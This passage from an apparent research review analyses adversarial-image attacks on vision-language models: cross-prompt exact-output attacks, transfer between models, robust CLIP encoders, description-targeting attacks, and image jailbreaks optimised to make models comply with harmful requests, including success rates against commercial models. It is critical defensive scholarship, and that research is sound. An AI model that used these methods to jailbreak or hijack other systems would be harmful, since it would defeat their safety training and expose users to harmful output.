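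The image therefore has to produce the target even when the prompt has shifted in the direction that most hinders it. After training, the attacker discards the prompt changes and pairs the image with ordinary questions.

Adding more written prompts helps less. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because training on shifted embeddings covers points between and around real prompts that no written prompt would reach. In their plots, the shifted embeddings hardly overlap with the original ones, yet each shifted token is still closest to the token it started from.

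The tests used photographs from MS-COCO and a budget of 16/255, and only exact matches counted as successes. The table shows results for the target "unknown" on OpenFlamingo-9B, an open version of DeepMind's Flamingo. Extra attention layers inside Flamingo's language model give it access to the image vectors, whereas LLaVA places them among the words of the prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Trained on one prompt | Trained on ten prompts | CroPA, ten prompts |
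|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 24% | 67% | 92% |
| Questions about the particular image | 39% | 86% | 98% |
| Requests for a one-word label | 21% | 64% | 70% |
| Requests for a caption | 5% | 31% | 34% |
| Overall | 22% | 62% | 74% |

Most of CroPA's advantage over ordinary training on ten prompts comes from the two kinds of question. For captions, the advantage is only three percentage points. With 100 written prompts, CroPA still leads overall, reaching 77% compared with 60% for ordinary training. On BLIP-2, it reaches 92% compared with 69%.

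The attack's success also depends on the target text. On OpenFlamingo, CroPA forces "metaphor" in 87% of cases but "not sure" in only 55%, although "not sure" is a much more natural reply to a question about a picture. Luo and colleagues found no relation between success and the target's length or meaning.

Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, repeated these experiments and got similar numbers: 77% for "unknown", 87% for "metaphor" and 50% for "not sure". They also found that success on individual kinds of prompt rose and fell as training continued, though the overall average does not show this. Two independent sets of runs therefore support the claim about transfer across prompts, although the second used the original team's code.

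### CroPA between models

Luo and colleagues also tried CroPA's images on other models, and success between clearly different architectures was close to zero. They give detailed figures only for BLIP-2 (with the language model OPT-2.7B) and InstructBLIP (with Vicuna-7B). Images computed on BLIP-2 produced the exact target on InstructBLIP in 8% of cases, and images computed on InstructBLIP did so on BLIP-2 in 6%. On BLIP-2 itself, CroPA with ten prompts succeeds in 86% of cases.

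The attack again loses most of its effect between two models that share an encoder, though not quite all of it this time, perhaps because one word is an easier target than a nine-word sentence. Images computed on BLIP-2 made InstructBLIP answer "unknown" to 15% of requests for a label and 11% of requests for a caption, but to none of the general questions. CroPA does somewhat better than ordinary training on ten prompts, which gives 2% and 4% in the two directions, so training against hostile prompts may slightly improve transfer to a new language model.

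Mittal and colleagues write that targeted transfer is notably higher between models with similar encoders, such as from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP, and varies drastically otherwise. They give no targeted figures of their own to support this and instead reprint those of Luo and colleagues. They consider targeted rates a poor basis for comparison because architectures differ in how they use visual information, so they report untargeted rates.

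Their table covers CroPA and a variant they developed. The variant combines a loss on the answer with a form of feature matching. This second loss pulls the encoder's value vectors (the part of its attention layers that carries each patch's content) towards those of a generated picture of the target. The encoder column below combines information about these models from several papers.

| Computed on | Tested on | Encoder | CroPA, untargeted | With value vectors, untargeted |
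|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | Same | 50.7% | 68.5% |
| InstructBLIP | BLIP-2 | Same | 22.9% | 49.0% |
| BLIP-2 | LLaVA | Different | 30.4% | 53.3% |
| InstructBLIP | LLaVA | Different | 13.5% | 35.6% |
| BLIP-2 | OpenFlamingo | Different | 14.4% | 23.4% |
| InstructBLIP | OpenFlamingo | Different | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| OpenFlamingo | LLaVA | Same or nearly so | 3.7% | 10.3% |
| OpenFlamingo | BLIP-2 | Different | 3.4% | 10.1% |
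| OpenFlamingo | InstructBLIP | Different | 2.9% | 9.4% |

The surrogate seems to matter at least as much as whether the encoders match, since BLIP-2's images do better than OpenFlamingo's on every victim they have in common. The pair with the highest rate shares an encoder, but so do OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, and transfer between them is among the lowest in the table. Both use CLIP's ViT-L/14, possibly at different resolutions. BLIP-2 uses a different encoder, yet its images do eight times as well on LLaVA as OpenFlamingo's.

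Mittal and colleagues are probably mistaken when they say that BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP also use CLIP's ViT-L/14 as their encoder, which would mean that all four models share it. *X-Transfer Attacks* lists EVA-CLIP as BLIP-2's encoder, and the value-vector attack on BLIP-2 uses encoder layers 14 to 29, while ViT-L/14 has only 24 layers.

There are two further reasons for caution. First, some of the rates are implausibly low for an untargeted measure. A model can word a caption in many ways, so a perturbation budget of 16/255 should change captions often, yet images computed on OpenFlamingo succeeded on only 3.8% of BLIP-2's captions. The team may have counted successes by a stricter rule than the one they describe. Second, an appendix table lists zeros for all images computed on OpenFlamingo and tested on BLIP-2 or InstructBLIP, while the main table lists rates of up to 10% for these pairs.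 The appendix table may show targeted success, but it isn't labeled that way.

The extra loss on the encoder's value vectors raises transfer in all nine rows. We would expect this if a loss on the answer alone depends too much on one model's later layers. But we can't tell from untargeted rates whether the victim models moved towards the chosen answer.

### Injecting the target at every position

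Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens*, noticed a weakness in such images. When they read off which words the model associates with each image vector, an altered photograph of a cat still mostly gave "cat", although the attack targeted "dog". A new question can then make the model describe a cat again.

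Their Contextual Injection Attack (CIA) therefore trains the image on three losses at once. These make the target word more likely at the positions of the image vectors, at the positions of the user's text, and in the answer, with weights of 0.36, 0.24 and 0.40 in the main experiments. Yang and colleagues report an average success rate of 83.5% over 21 target words on BLIP-2, compared with 67.5% for CroPA. On LLaVA, the rates are 59.1% and 33.9%.

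Mittal and colleagues found the opposite in their tests on BLIP-2, where CIA reached 37% and CroPA 80%. They used different target texts and may also have scored the outputs differently. Yang and colleagues define success as misleading the model and show "A dog in this image" among CIA's outputs for the target "dog", which an exact-match rule would reject.

CIA's results are for transfer across prompts. Mittal and colleagues also tested it across models but left it out of their comparison because its transfer was negligible, though they again give no figures. They attribute the poor transfer to CIA's dependence on the structure of one model's encoders. That is plausible, since CIA ties the image to one model at more points than CroPA does, but CroPA also optimises through a single model and has much the same problem.

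### Replacing only the encoder

In the transfer tests so far, switching models usually changed several components at once. But in *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) replaced the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo with a version trained to resist small perturbations, and left the connector and language model unchanged.

This works only if the new encoder still gives ordinary pictures the embeddings that the later layers expect. Their training method, FARE, therefore minimises

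Σ max ‖ φ(z) − φ₀(x) ‖², where z ranges over all images within ε of x.

φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one. For every training picture x, the method looks for the altered version z whose new embedding lies farthest from the picture's original embedding, then adjusts the encoder to bring it back. Two passes through ImageNet without labels were enough, at about 0.2% of the cost of training CLIP.

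An older method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to classify altered ImageNet pictures correctly, using text embeddings of the class names. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), a paper on making CLIP robust, credits TeCoA with starting the supervised line of such training. TeCoA disturbs the later layers more because it doesn't try to preserve the original embeddings.

In one demonstration, the attacker alters a picture of a busy street by at most 4/255 so that LLaVA replies with a web link. The attack works with the original encoder, but LLaVA describes people in the picture instead when it uses a FARE or TeCoA encoder trained at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues report that only encoders trained at 4/255, not those trained at 2/255, fully resist such targeted attacks.

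They also measured how far attacks could lower LLaVA's scores on two captioning and two question-answering datasets. These attacks were untargeted.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Average score, clean images | Average score, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 |

The new encoder lowers LLaVA's score on clean images by 11 points, and under attack the model still performs well below its normal level. Resisting an attack that forces a chosen sentence is evidently much easier than answering correctly under attack. OpenFlamingo shows the same pattern, with its score under attack rising from 0.4 to 14.3, so the effect doesn't depend on one language model.

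The attacks in this study were aimed at each version of the model, so they test robustness more than transfer. But an image computed with the new encoder's own gradients should normally work at least as well as one carried over from the original encoder, so if it fails, the transferred image very probably fails too. This holds only for small perturbation budgets. CroPA and CIA use 16/255, four times what these encoders were trained to withstand.

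Changing the encoder alone can thus stop an exact-output attack, and the results on BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP indicate that changing what comes after the encoder nearly always stops it too. Rewording the question changes neither part of the model, and LLaVA's language model receives the same 576 image vectors whatever the user asks. Training an image on 52,000 instructions or against hostile prompts makes it work with different wording but doesn't prepare it for different model weights, so success on every prompt is no evidence that the image will work on a second model.

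## Diffusion models, trained generators and intermediate layers: four later attacks

Attacks that aim for a description instead of an exact string can also fail to transfer. For example, AttackVLM's MF-ii method, which matches a single reference picture, barely changed LLaVA's answers. Between 2024 and 2026, four teams tried to improve on this, each with a different explanation for the failure.

### AdvDiffVLM: more natural changes

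*Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* introduces AdvDiffVLM. Its developers argue that ordinary attacks transfer poorly because they add unnatural noise, and that changes closer to real image content would transfer better.

To produce such changes they use a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. The attack adds some noise to the original photograph and lets the diffusion model remove it again. At every step it also pushes the image in the direction that increases

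Σᵢ wᵢ · cos( φᵢ(x), φᵢ(r) ).

Here x is the current image, r is a generated picture of the target, and φ₁ to φ₄ are four CLIP encoders (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32). The weights wᵢ change during the attack to keep it from progressing faster on one surrogate than on the others. A mask spreads the changes over the image while mostly avoiding the important areas. The method does not limit how much a pixel value can change.

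The team compared AdvDiffVLM with other attacks that used the same four surrogates and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They counted an attack as successful if the victim's description included the target's main object. The table leaves out UniDiffuser, which uses one of the surrogates as its encoder; nearly every attack on it succeeded.

| Attack | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Img2Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
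| Reference matching on four encoders | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| The same with random image transformations (SIA) | 49.6% | 40.4% | 84.7% | 27.0% |
| SIA with a more elaborate ensemble method (SIA-CWA) | 51.8% | 47.8% | 89.5% | 40.6% |
| AdvDiffVLM | 66.7% | 58.6% | 91.2% | 43.8% |

SIA, which doesn't use diffusion, brings by far the largest improvement. It divides the image into blocks and transforms them at random during the attack, so the perturbation can't depend on an exact arrangement of pixels. AdvDiffVLM improves on SIA-CWA by 15 percentage points on BLIP-2, but by less than two on LLaVA-1.5, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

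The number of surrogates matters more than the diffusion model. With ViT-B/32 as the only surrogate, AdvDiffVLM's gain in CLIP similarity over clean images fell from 0.150 to 0.035 on BLIP-2 and from 0.202 to 0.060 on LLaVA-1.5. SIA did slightly better on both victims in this test. AdvDiffVLM's developers attribute the drop to the poor gradient estimate that a single surrogate gives. AdvDiffVLM's mask, which makes the images look more natural, slightly reduced transfer.

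Naturalness seems to help against the DiffPure defence, which adds noise to an incoming image and then removes it with a diffusion model. After DiffPure, AdvDiffVLM succeeded on 10.2% of images against BLIP-2 and 18.0% against LLaVA-1.5, compared with 2.6% and 4.0% for SIA-CWA. But robustness to DiffPure is different from transfer to a new encoder, and the ablations provide little evidence that unnatural noise was the main obstacle to transfer.

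### AnyAttack: a generator trained without labels

AdvDiffVLM and AttackVLM optimise each image separately. In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) instead trained a network that takes the embedding of any target image and produces a perturbation in a single pass. They focused more on the training data than on the surrogate. Earlier generators learned from labelled targets, and the team thought it unrealistic to expect a generator trained on ImageNet to work against VLMs.

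Their training needs no labels, because each picture serves as its own target. In simplified notation, the generator G learns to

minimise distance( f( r + G(f(x)) ), f(x) ),

where f is CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, x is the target picture and r is an unrelated photograph. The perturbation has a budget of 16/255. Because G never sees r, it has to produce a pattern that works on any photograph. The loss also pushes the altered image's embedding away from those of the other pictures in the batch.

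Zhang and colleagues first trained G on LAION-400M, about 400 million images from the web, and then on smaller collections such as MS-COCO. In the second phase they added two auxiliary surrogates to improve transfer between encoders: a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels and a ViT-L/14 from the EVA family.

The ablation used CLIP models as victims rather than full VLMs, and the task was to match altered images with captions of the target picture. On CLIP's ViT-L/14, average recall was 17.3% without the auxiliary surrogates and 33.7% with them. MF-ii scored below 1%, and the best attack adapted from image classification scored 15.2%. Training a generator from scratch on the smaller collection gave significantly worse results, so the large-scale training is useful. Without the auxiliary surrogates, however, the large-scale generator beat the best adapted attack by only 2.1 percentage points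 on ViT-L/14.

The pattern is clearer on VLMs. Zhang and colleagues scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions and gives more weight to informative words.

| Victim | MF-ii | Best adapted classifier attack | AnyAttack, no auxiliary surrogates | AnyAttack, both auxiliary surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 3.4 | 12.4 | 6.1 | 13.0 |
| BLIP-2 | 3.6 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
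| InstructBLIP | 3.4 | 11.8 | 7.0 | 20.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 5.3 |

Without the auxiliary surrogates, AnyAttack does worse than the adapted classifier attack on all four victims. One of the auxiliary surrogates is related to the EVA-CLIP encoder in BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which may explain some of the improvement on those three models. It can't be the only reason, because scores also rise on BLIP and on CLIP's own encoders.

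All these scores are low. Captioning models usually score above 100 on ordinary MS-COCO photographs, so a score of 13 means few captions can have described the target well. For captions from open VLMs, *AnyAttack* reports only overlap scores like these, and no success rate. It also doesn't test UniDiffuser or LLaVA, so its results can't be compared directly with those of the other three methods. *VisInject* (2026), which reuses the published generator, points out that an attacker can choose the target image but not a particular phrase.

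### Chain of Attack: captioning the image at every step

According to *Chain of Attack*, earlier methods neglected the relation between images and text by matching only visual features. The proposed remedy is to represent each picture by a mixture of its own embedding and its caption's:

F = α · f(image) + (1 − α) · g(caption).

The attack then increases cos(F_altered, F_target) − β · cos(F_altered, F_clean), which pulls the image towards the target and pushes it away from the original content. After every step, ClipCap, a small public model, generates a new caption for the altered image, and the attack recomputes F. In one example, the caption changes from a fish in a swimming pool to a boy swimming in a pool, and finally to a girl playing tennis. The surrogate is CLIP's ViT-B/16 and the budget is 8/255.

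The changing caption probably brings only a modest benefit. A caption consists of discrete words, so no gradient flows back through it to the pixels. It can influence the update only by shifting the direction in which the attack pulls the image's embedding.

The ablation covers only UniDiffuser. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was roughly similar to the target text and had the same main objects.

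| Method | Success on UniDiffuser |
|---|---|
| MF-ii | 90.0% |
| With mixed embeddings | 90.6% |
| With a new caption at every step | 91.7% |
| With the push away from the original | 94.2% |

UniDiffuser was a poor choice for this test because MF-ii already succeeded on nine images in ten. The surrogate is also closely related to UniDiffuser's encoder, so there was little surrogate-specific behaviour to remove. LLaVA-1.5 leaves far more room for improvement. The full method raised success from 2.6% to 14.5% on its 7-billion-parameter version and from 3.6% to 12.3% on its 13-billion version, but the team didn't test which component produced the gains.

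Some of the improvement on LLaVA-1.5 also depends on tuning against the victim. The main results for four victims match the best of five α values tried on each, and the best value is different for each victim. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5, similarity to the target was 0.446 for clean images and 0.487 with the best α, but at most 0.462 with the other four. An attacker with only a surrogate wouldn't know which value to use.

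Raising the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 32/255 increased the same score only from 0.487 to 0.493, so perturbation size evidently did not limit this attack.

### SGHA-Attack: several references and several layers

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, identify two ways in which earlier attacks overfit the surrogate. A single reference picture shows the target in only one form, which may suit one encoder better than another. And matching only the encoder's final output ignores its intermediate layers. Their attack keeps AttackVLM's text matching (MF-it) and adds three terms to the objective:

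1. The first term pulls the image's embedding towards those of five generated pictures of the target, selected from a larger pool for their similarity to the target text.
2. The second works on three layers in the upper half of the encoder. In each layer it pulls both the vector that summarises the image and the average of the patch vectors towards those of the five pictures.
3. The third pulls the summary vectors in the same layers towards vectors from the corresponding layers of the text encoder.

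The method gives higher weights to reference pictures that fit the text better, but with the chosen settings the first term is practically a plain average. Two pictures whose similarities to the text differ by 0.1 receive weights within about 2% of each other.

The ablation is more informative than the one for Chain of Attack because it includes LLaVA. Success again means that GPT-4 judged the answer to match the target.

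| Objective | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching only (MF-it) | 48.2% | 70.6% | 27.6% |
| With five references | 83.2% | 83.3% | 66.1% |
| With intermediate image layers | 84.9% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| With intermediate text layers | 78.2% | 83.3% | 62.6% |
| With references and image layers | 88.8% | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| All terms | 89.4% | 94.7% | 96.4% |

These results support the argument about intermediate layers well, especially on LLaVA. They also fit the earlier suggestion that AttackVLM fails on LLaVA because it matches only the image's summary vector, not its patch vectors. However, the ablation doesn't separate the two, so it can't confirm which matters.

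The evidence for using several references is weaker. MF-ii, which uses one reference and no text matching, reaches 72.1% on UniDiffuser, 82.8% on BLIP-2 and 61.0% on LLaVA. Most of the improvement in the second row therefore comes from having a reference picture at all. The intermediate text layers add no clear improvement once the other two terms are present.

### The recurring victims under one protocol

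Success rates are hard to compare across papers, even when GPT-4 is the judge in each. For MF-ii on UniDiffuser, *Chain of Attack* gives an average CLIP similarity of 0.700 and a success rate of 90.0%. Wang and colleagues found almost the same similarity, 0.697, but a success rate of 72.1%, probably because their judging was stricter.

The table below therefore uses only their tests, in which they ran all the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs paired with random MS-COCO captions. They did not test AnyAttack. The perturbation budget was 8/255, except for AdvDiffVLM, which has no cap. Judging by the reported signal-to-noise ratios, AdvDiffVLM's images differ from the originals by about 18 levels on a 0–255 scale (root mean square), compared with about 5 for MF-ii.

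| Attack | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF-it (2023) | 48.2% | 70.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |
| MF-ii (2023) | 72.1% | 82.8% | 81.0% | 61.0% |
| AdvDiffVLM | 51.9% | 32.9% | 31.5% | 25.4% |
| Chain of Attack | 73.2% | 80.2% | 78.7% | 42.4% |
| SGHA-Attack | 89.4% | 94.7% | 95.6% | 96.4% |

LLaVA was the hardest of these four models to attack in 2023, and it still is for every attack except SGHA-Attack, for which it is marginally the easiest. This comparison doesn't include Img2Prompt, the other model that AttackVLM's transfer stage hardly affected. Img2Prompt was the hardest model to attack in AdvDiffVLM's own tests, at 43.8%.

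In AdvDiffVLM's own tests, however, LLaVA-1.5 was much easier to attack than BLIP-2 or MiniGPT-4, which contradicts the table on LLaVA. This is probably because all four of AdvDiffVLM's surrogates come from the same CLIP family as LLaVA's encoder, whereas BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 use EVA-CLIP. How hard a model is to attack thus depends partly on which surrogates the attacker has.

Wang and colleagues also tested InstructBLIP, which shares its encoder with BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. For each of the eight attacks they ran, success rates on these three victim models differed by at most four percentage points, although the models have different later layers. Exact-output attacks, by contrast, lost nearly all their effect between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. For attacks that target a description, the encoder seems to matter far more than the later layers.

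### Did the surrogates match the victims?

The 2023 methods have surprisingly high success rates in this table. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, MF-ii raised LLaVA's similarity to the target by 0.012. In the 2026 tests, with the same budget and number of steps, MF-ii raised it by 0.226. The gain on BLIP-2 rose from 0.091 to 0.310, although the 2026 tests used a version of BLIP-2 with a larger language model. Only the gain on UniDiffuser stayed about the same, at 0.298 in 2023 and 0.275 in 2026.

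UniDiffuser is also the only victim whose encoder was probably the surrogate in 2023. The simplest explanation for the other increases is that Wang and colleagues used a surrogate matched to each victim's encoder. They don't say so outright, but they give layer settings for ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-G encoders, the sizes in UniDiffuser, LLaVA and BLIP-2. They also checked the settings for the two larger sizes on LLaVA and BLIP-2.

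If this is right, most of the table shows how well each attack exploits an encoder in the victim, and reveals little about transfer between encoders. Wang and colleagues call the victims black-box, but gray-box would be more accurate. AdvDiffVLM may be disadvantaged in the comparison because its usual surrogates include UniDiffuser's encoder but not those of the other three. That would explain why it does best on UniDiffuser.

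Matched surrogates would also help explain LLaVA's tiny gain in 2023. If MF-ii can raise LLaVA's score by 0.226 when the surrogate matches LLaVA's encoder, the gain of only 0.012 suggests that AttackVLM used a different encoder, probably ViT-B/32. Both explanations considered earlier would then be partly true. MF-ii transfers badly to LLaVA from another encoder, and even with a matching one it misses some of the information the language model receives, which SGHA-Attack's layer matching captures.

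### Newer victims

LLaVA-NeXT is the hardest open model to attack in Wang and colleagues' tests. It combines the 336-pixel version of CLIP's ViT-L/14 with a language model of 72 billion parameters. MF-ii succeeds on 15.6% of images, Chain of Attack on 10.6%, AdvDiffVLM on 5.8% and SGHA-Attack on 73.4%. The difficulty is more likely due to the encoder than to the language model, because the later layers mattered little for the three victims with EVA-CLIP, but no test changed the encoder and the language model separately.

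Even SGHA-Attack loses much of its effect under JPEG compression. At quality 75, its success rate falls from 73.4% to 15.8% on LLaVA-NeXT, from 96.4% to 38.1% on LLaVA and from 94.7% to 27.4% on BLIP-2. On UniDiffuser it falls much less, to 77.1%. The older attacks lose even more on most victim models, and MF-ii drops to 11.4% on LLaVA.

Wang and colleagues also tested 100 image and text pairs on three commercial models from 2024, whose encoders they could not have deliberately matched when choosing surrogates. They used three CLIP encoders as surrogates and combined their objective with M-Attack, a method designed for commercial models.

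| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 20% | 8% | 3% |
| 16/255, with three times as many steps | 79% | 67% | 26% |

With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack succeeds around 95% of the time on BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, but on at most one image in five against the commercial services. We would expect this gap if the open victim models shared their encoders with the surrogates, although unknown defences or image processing in the commercial services could also contribute.

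## Image jailbreaks that did not transfer: a test on more than 40 models

The attacks in the previous section only had to make a VLM describe something else, and they worked best when the surrogate apparently matched the victim's encoder. An image jailbreak has to make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. If jailbreaks transferred in the same way, one image computed on an open model could jailbreak every VLM that reuses that model's encoder. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open VLMs and found almost no transfer, even when surrogate and victim had the same encoder.

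The team had good reasons to expect their image jailbreaks to transfer. Other researchers had already jailbroken individual VLMs with altered images, and adversarial images often transfer between classifiers. GCG, an attack that appends a computed string of text to the user's request, had also transferred from open language models to GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

### Models that differ in one part

To vary one part of a VLM at a time, Schaeffer and colleagues used Prismatic, a suite of several dozen VLMs that includes a reproduction of LLaVA-1.5. They added 18 models of their own with the same training code, combining each of six language models with each of three encoder set-ups. The collection varies in four respects:

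| Respect | Variants |
|---|---|
| Encoder | CLIP; SigLIP, which also learned from images with captions; SigLIP combined with DINOv2, which learned from images alone |
| Language model | Vicuna and several versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi |
| Training data | LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, alone or with one or two further collections |
| Training procedure | One stage or two; one to three passes (epochs) through the data |

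Only some of the language models had learned to refuse harmful requests before they became part of a VLM. Unlike commercial models, the Prismatic VLMs had no further safety training after assembly.

### One image for many requests

For this attack, the attacker collects pairs of a harmful request qₙ and a compliant answer rₙ, and looks for the single image x that minimises

L(x) = −Σₙ Σ_M log P_M( rₙ | qₙ, x ).

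M ranges over the surrogates, and P_M is the probability that model M assigns to the answer. With one surrogate and one fixed answer, this is the loss used in exact-output attacks. Here the answers vary by request, so the image has to change how the model responds in general. As in exact-output attacks, the gradient passes through the whole VLM.

Schaeffer and colleagues call an image universal if it works for diverse requests, and they tested their images on requests outside the training set. The largest of their three datasets had 48,000 pairs for training and 12,000 for testing.

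The methods appendix lists 512 by 512 pixel images and 50,000 optimisation steps, but no perturbation budget. Some images started as random noise, where there is little reason to limit visible change. The images were therefore probably not subtle alterations of a photograph, and a tight budget can't explain why they failed on other models.

Claude 3 Opus graded each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking), and the team rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 100%. The percentages are average grades, not attack success rates, so a score of 50% could mean that the model complied fully with half the requests or halfway with all of them. The team discarded the results of two specialised classifiers, which often disagreed with the team's own judgement.

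### Single models and ensembles of eight

The team first attacked 30 VLMs one at a time. Within 500 steps, every image jailbroke the model it was optimized on, whether or not the underlying language model had been trained to refuse. The images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same encoder or language model. Changing the starting image or the text dataset made no difference.

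A matching encoder seemed to matter most for attacks that target a description. This is compatible with the failure of image jailbreaks to transfer. Description attacks imitate the embeddings of real pictures, which any VLM built on the same encoder as the surrogate has learned to interpret. The jailbreak loss, like the loss for an exact string, can also be low for embeddings that work only on the surrogate's later layers.

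Schaeffer and colleagues also computed one image on each of three sets of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its set but none outside it, even though computing images on ensembles had considerably improved targeted transfer between image classifiers.

Jailbreaking eight models at once took about as many steps as jailbreaking one, and the loss settled at the same level. So poor optimisation doesn't explain why the images failed to jailbreak models outside the ensemble.

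Schaeffer and colleagues' result concerns universal images that a standard optimiser computes end to end. They say explicitly that they are not claiming transfer attacks on VLMs are impossible. They lacked the computing power for more sophisticated methods, and write that optimising the images differently might have changed their findings considerably.

### Nearly identical models

To find out when transfer does occur, the team tested models that differ only in a detail of training. All started from the same CLIP encoder, the same 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and the same random connector weights. The surrogate, trained in one stage for one epoch, scored about 87.5% under attack.

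| How the victim differs from the surrogate | Score without the attack | Score with the surrogate's image |
|---|---|---|
| Additional training data | About 15% | 40–60% |
| Three epochs instead of one | About 30% | About 40% |
| Two training stages instead of one | Not stated | No transfer |

A substantial part of the effect remained after training on extra data. In the experiment on later checkpoints, transfer was strongest after 1.25 and 1.5 epochs, weaker after two and weakest after three. The ten-point gain at three epochs may not be real, because the team reports elsewhere that random sampling alone can shift scores by about ten points.

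They then attacked several of these nine relatives together. For each victim, they used one, two or eight of the others as surrogates. Transfer increased with the number of surrogates, and with eight the scores came close to the ceiling for every victim except the two-stage model, on which the images still had no effect. The pairs were the victim's closest relatives, so the other six surrogates were mostly less similar to it. Adding them still improved transfer, which suggests that a range of relatives is more useful than the nearest ones alone.

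The team calls these models "highly similar" but admits it has no mathematical definition of the term. In these experiments, highly similar models share their starting weights and most of their training. An attacker is unlikely to have eight models that similar to a commercial one.

### What the two-stage model suggests about the connector

In two-stage training, developers first train the connector while the language model stays fixed, then train both together. In one-stage training, they train both from the start. As Schaeffer and colleagues describe them, neither procedure trains the encoder, so the two models should compute the same embeddings from the jailbreak image, and the attack must fail somewhere after the encoder.

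In one-stage training the connector starts from random weights, but in two-stage training it has already learned a mapping when the second stage begins. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore treat two-stage training as giving the connector a different starting point. They conclude that how the encoder's output enters the language model plays a critical role in transfer.

This may be because two connectors that start from different initial weights can learn different mappings and still handle ordinary pictures equally well. Nothing in training makes those mappings match for embeddings far from those of ordinary pictures, which is probably where the embeddings of an unrestricted jailbreak image lie.

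But the experiment doesn't isolate the connector. The two language models also end up with different weights, because each adapts to its own connector. Comparing the two connectors' output vectors would show where the models diverge. The ensemble result for this victim is also hard to compare with the others, because none of its eight surrogates had two-stage training. An image computed on several related models with two-stage training might have worked.

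Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, provide a useful complement. They fine-tuned different parts of the open model Qwen2-VL on 3,927 examples designed to make it safer, then tried images computed on the original. Their rule counts an attack as successful if the answer contains the affirmative opening that the attacker chose and no refusal phrase. These are their results for ordinary jailbreak images on the 7-billion-parameter version:

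| Parts fine-tuned | 16/255 | 64/255 | No pixel limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the surrogate itself) | 84.7% | 97.2% | 98.8% |
| Language model | 41.2% | 70.8% | 43.1% |
| Language model and connector | 42.8% | 65.3% | 46.3% |
| Language model and encoder | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fine-tuning the connector along with the language model made almost no difference. This is consistent with the two-stage result, because brief fine-tuning changes a connector's weights only slightly, while the two-stage connector was trained differently from the start. Changing the encoder's weights, however, stopped the attack completely. A text-only attack succeeded in roughly 2% of cases on all four fine-tuned versions, so better refusal doesn't explain why the image attack failed on the encoder-tuned models.

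Wang and colleagues also built on the idea of attacking highly similar models. Their method simulates relatives of the victim, rather than collecting them, by randomly varying the surrogate's encoder and connector weights during the attack. It also adds text that tells the model how to begin its answer. On the fully fine-tuned model, the combination succeeded in 86.5% of cases, compared with 1.9% without the simulated relatives and 17.7% without the added text. The attack transferred poorly to GPT-4o and even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family. Simulating relatives evidently helps an attack image keep working after a model is fine-tuned, but doesn't help it work on a newly trained model.

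### Studies that report transfer

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, were among the first to jailbreak VLMs with a universal image. They optimised the image to make the model produce a small set of derogatory sentences and found that it also weakened refusals of unrelated requests. They report that the attack transfers among MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, these images made other models' answers more toxic but didn't fully jailbreak them. Both descriptions can be correct, because toxic language is a weaker outcome than useful help with a harmful request.

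The more direct contradiction comes from Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*. They computed images on three versions of MiniGPT-4 and report successful transfer to four other open VLMs, including LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Schaeffer and colleagues aren't certain why the results differ, but their reply in an appendix raises several problems with the evidence:

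- Niu and colleagues count any answer that doesn't begin with a listed refusal phrase, so nonsense can count as a success. Answers that merely rephrase the request also count.
- They give no success rates without the attack. Their rate of about 25% on LLaVA is roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues saw in their own models without any jailbreak.
- Many of the reported differences are around five percentage points, less than the random variation that Schaeffer and colleagues observed.
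- The images began as pictures of harmful objects related to the requests, and an answer that partly described the picture could count as a success.

Schaeffer and colleagues also gave LLaVA the request from one of the published examples of transfer, without an image, and got nearly the same answer. One example can't refute a table of results, but it shows why the missing no-image baseline matters. Their reply would be stronger if they had tested the original images under their own scoring rule.

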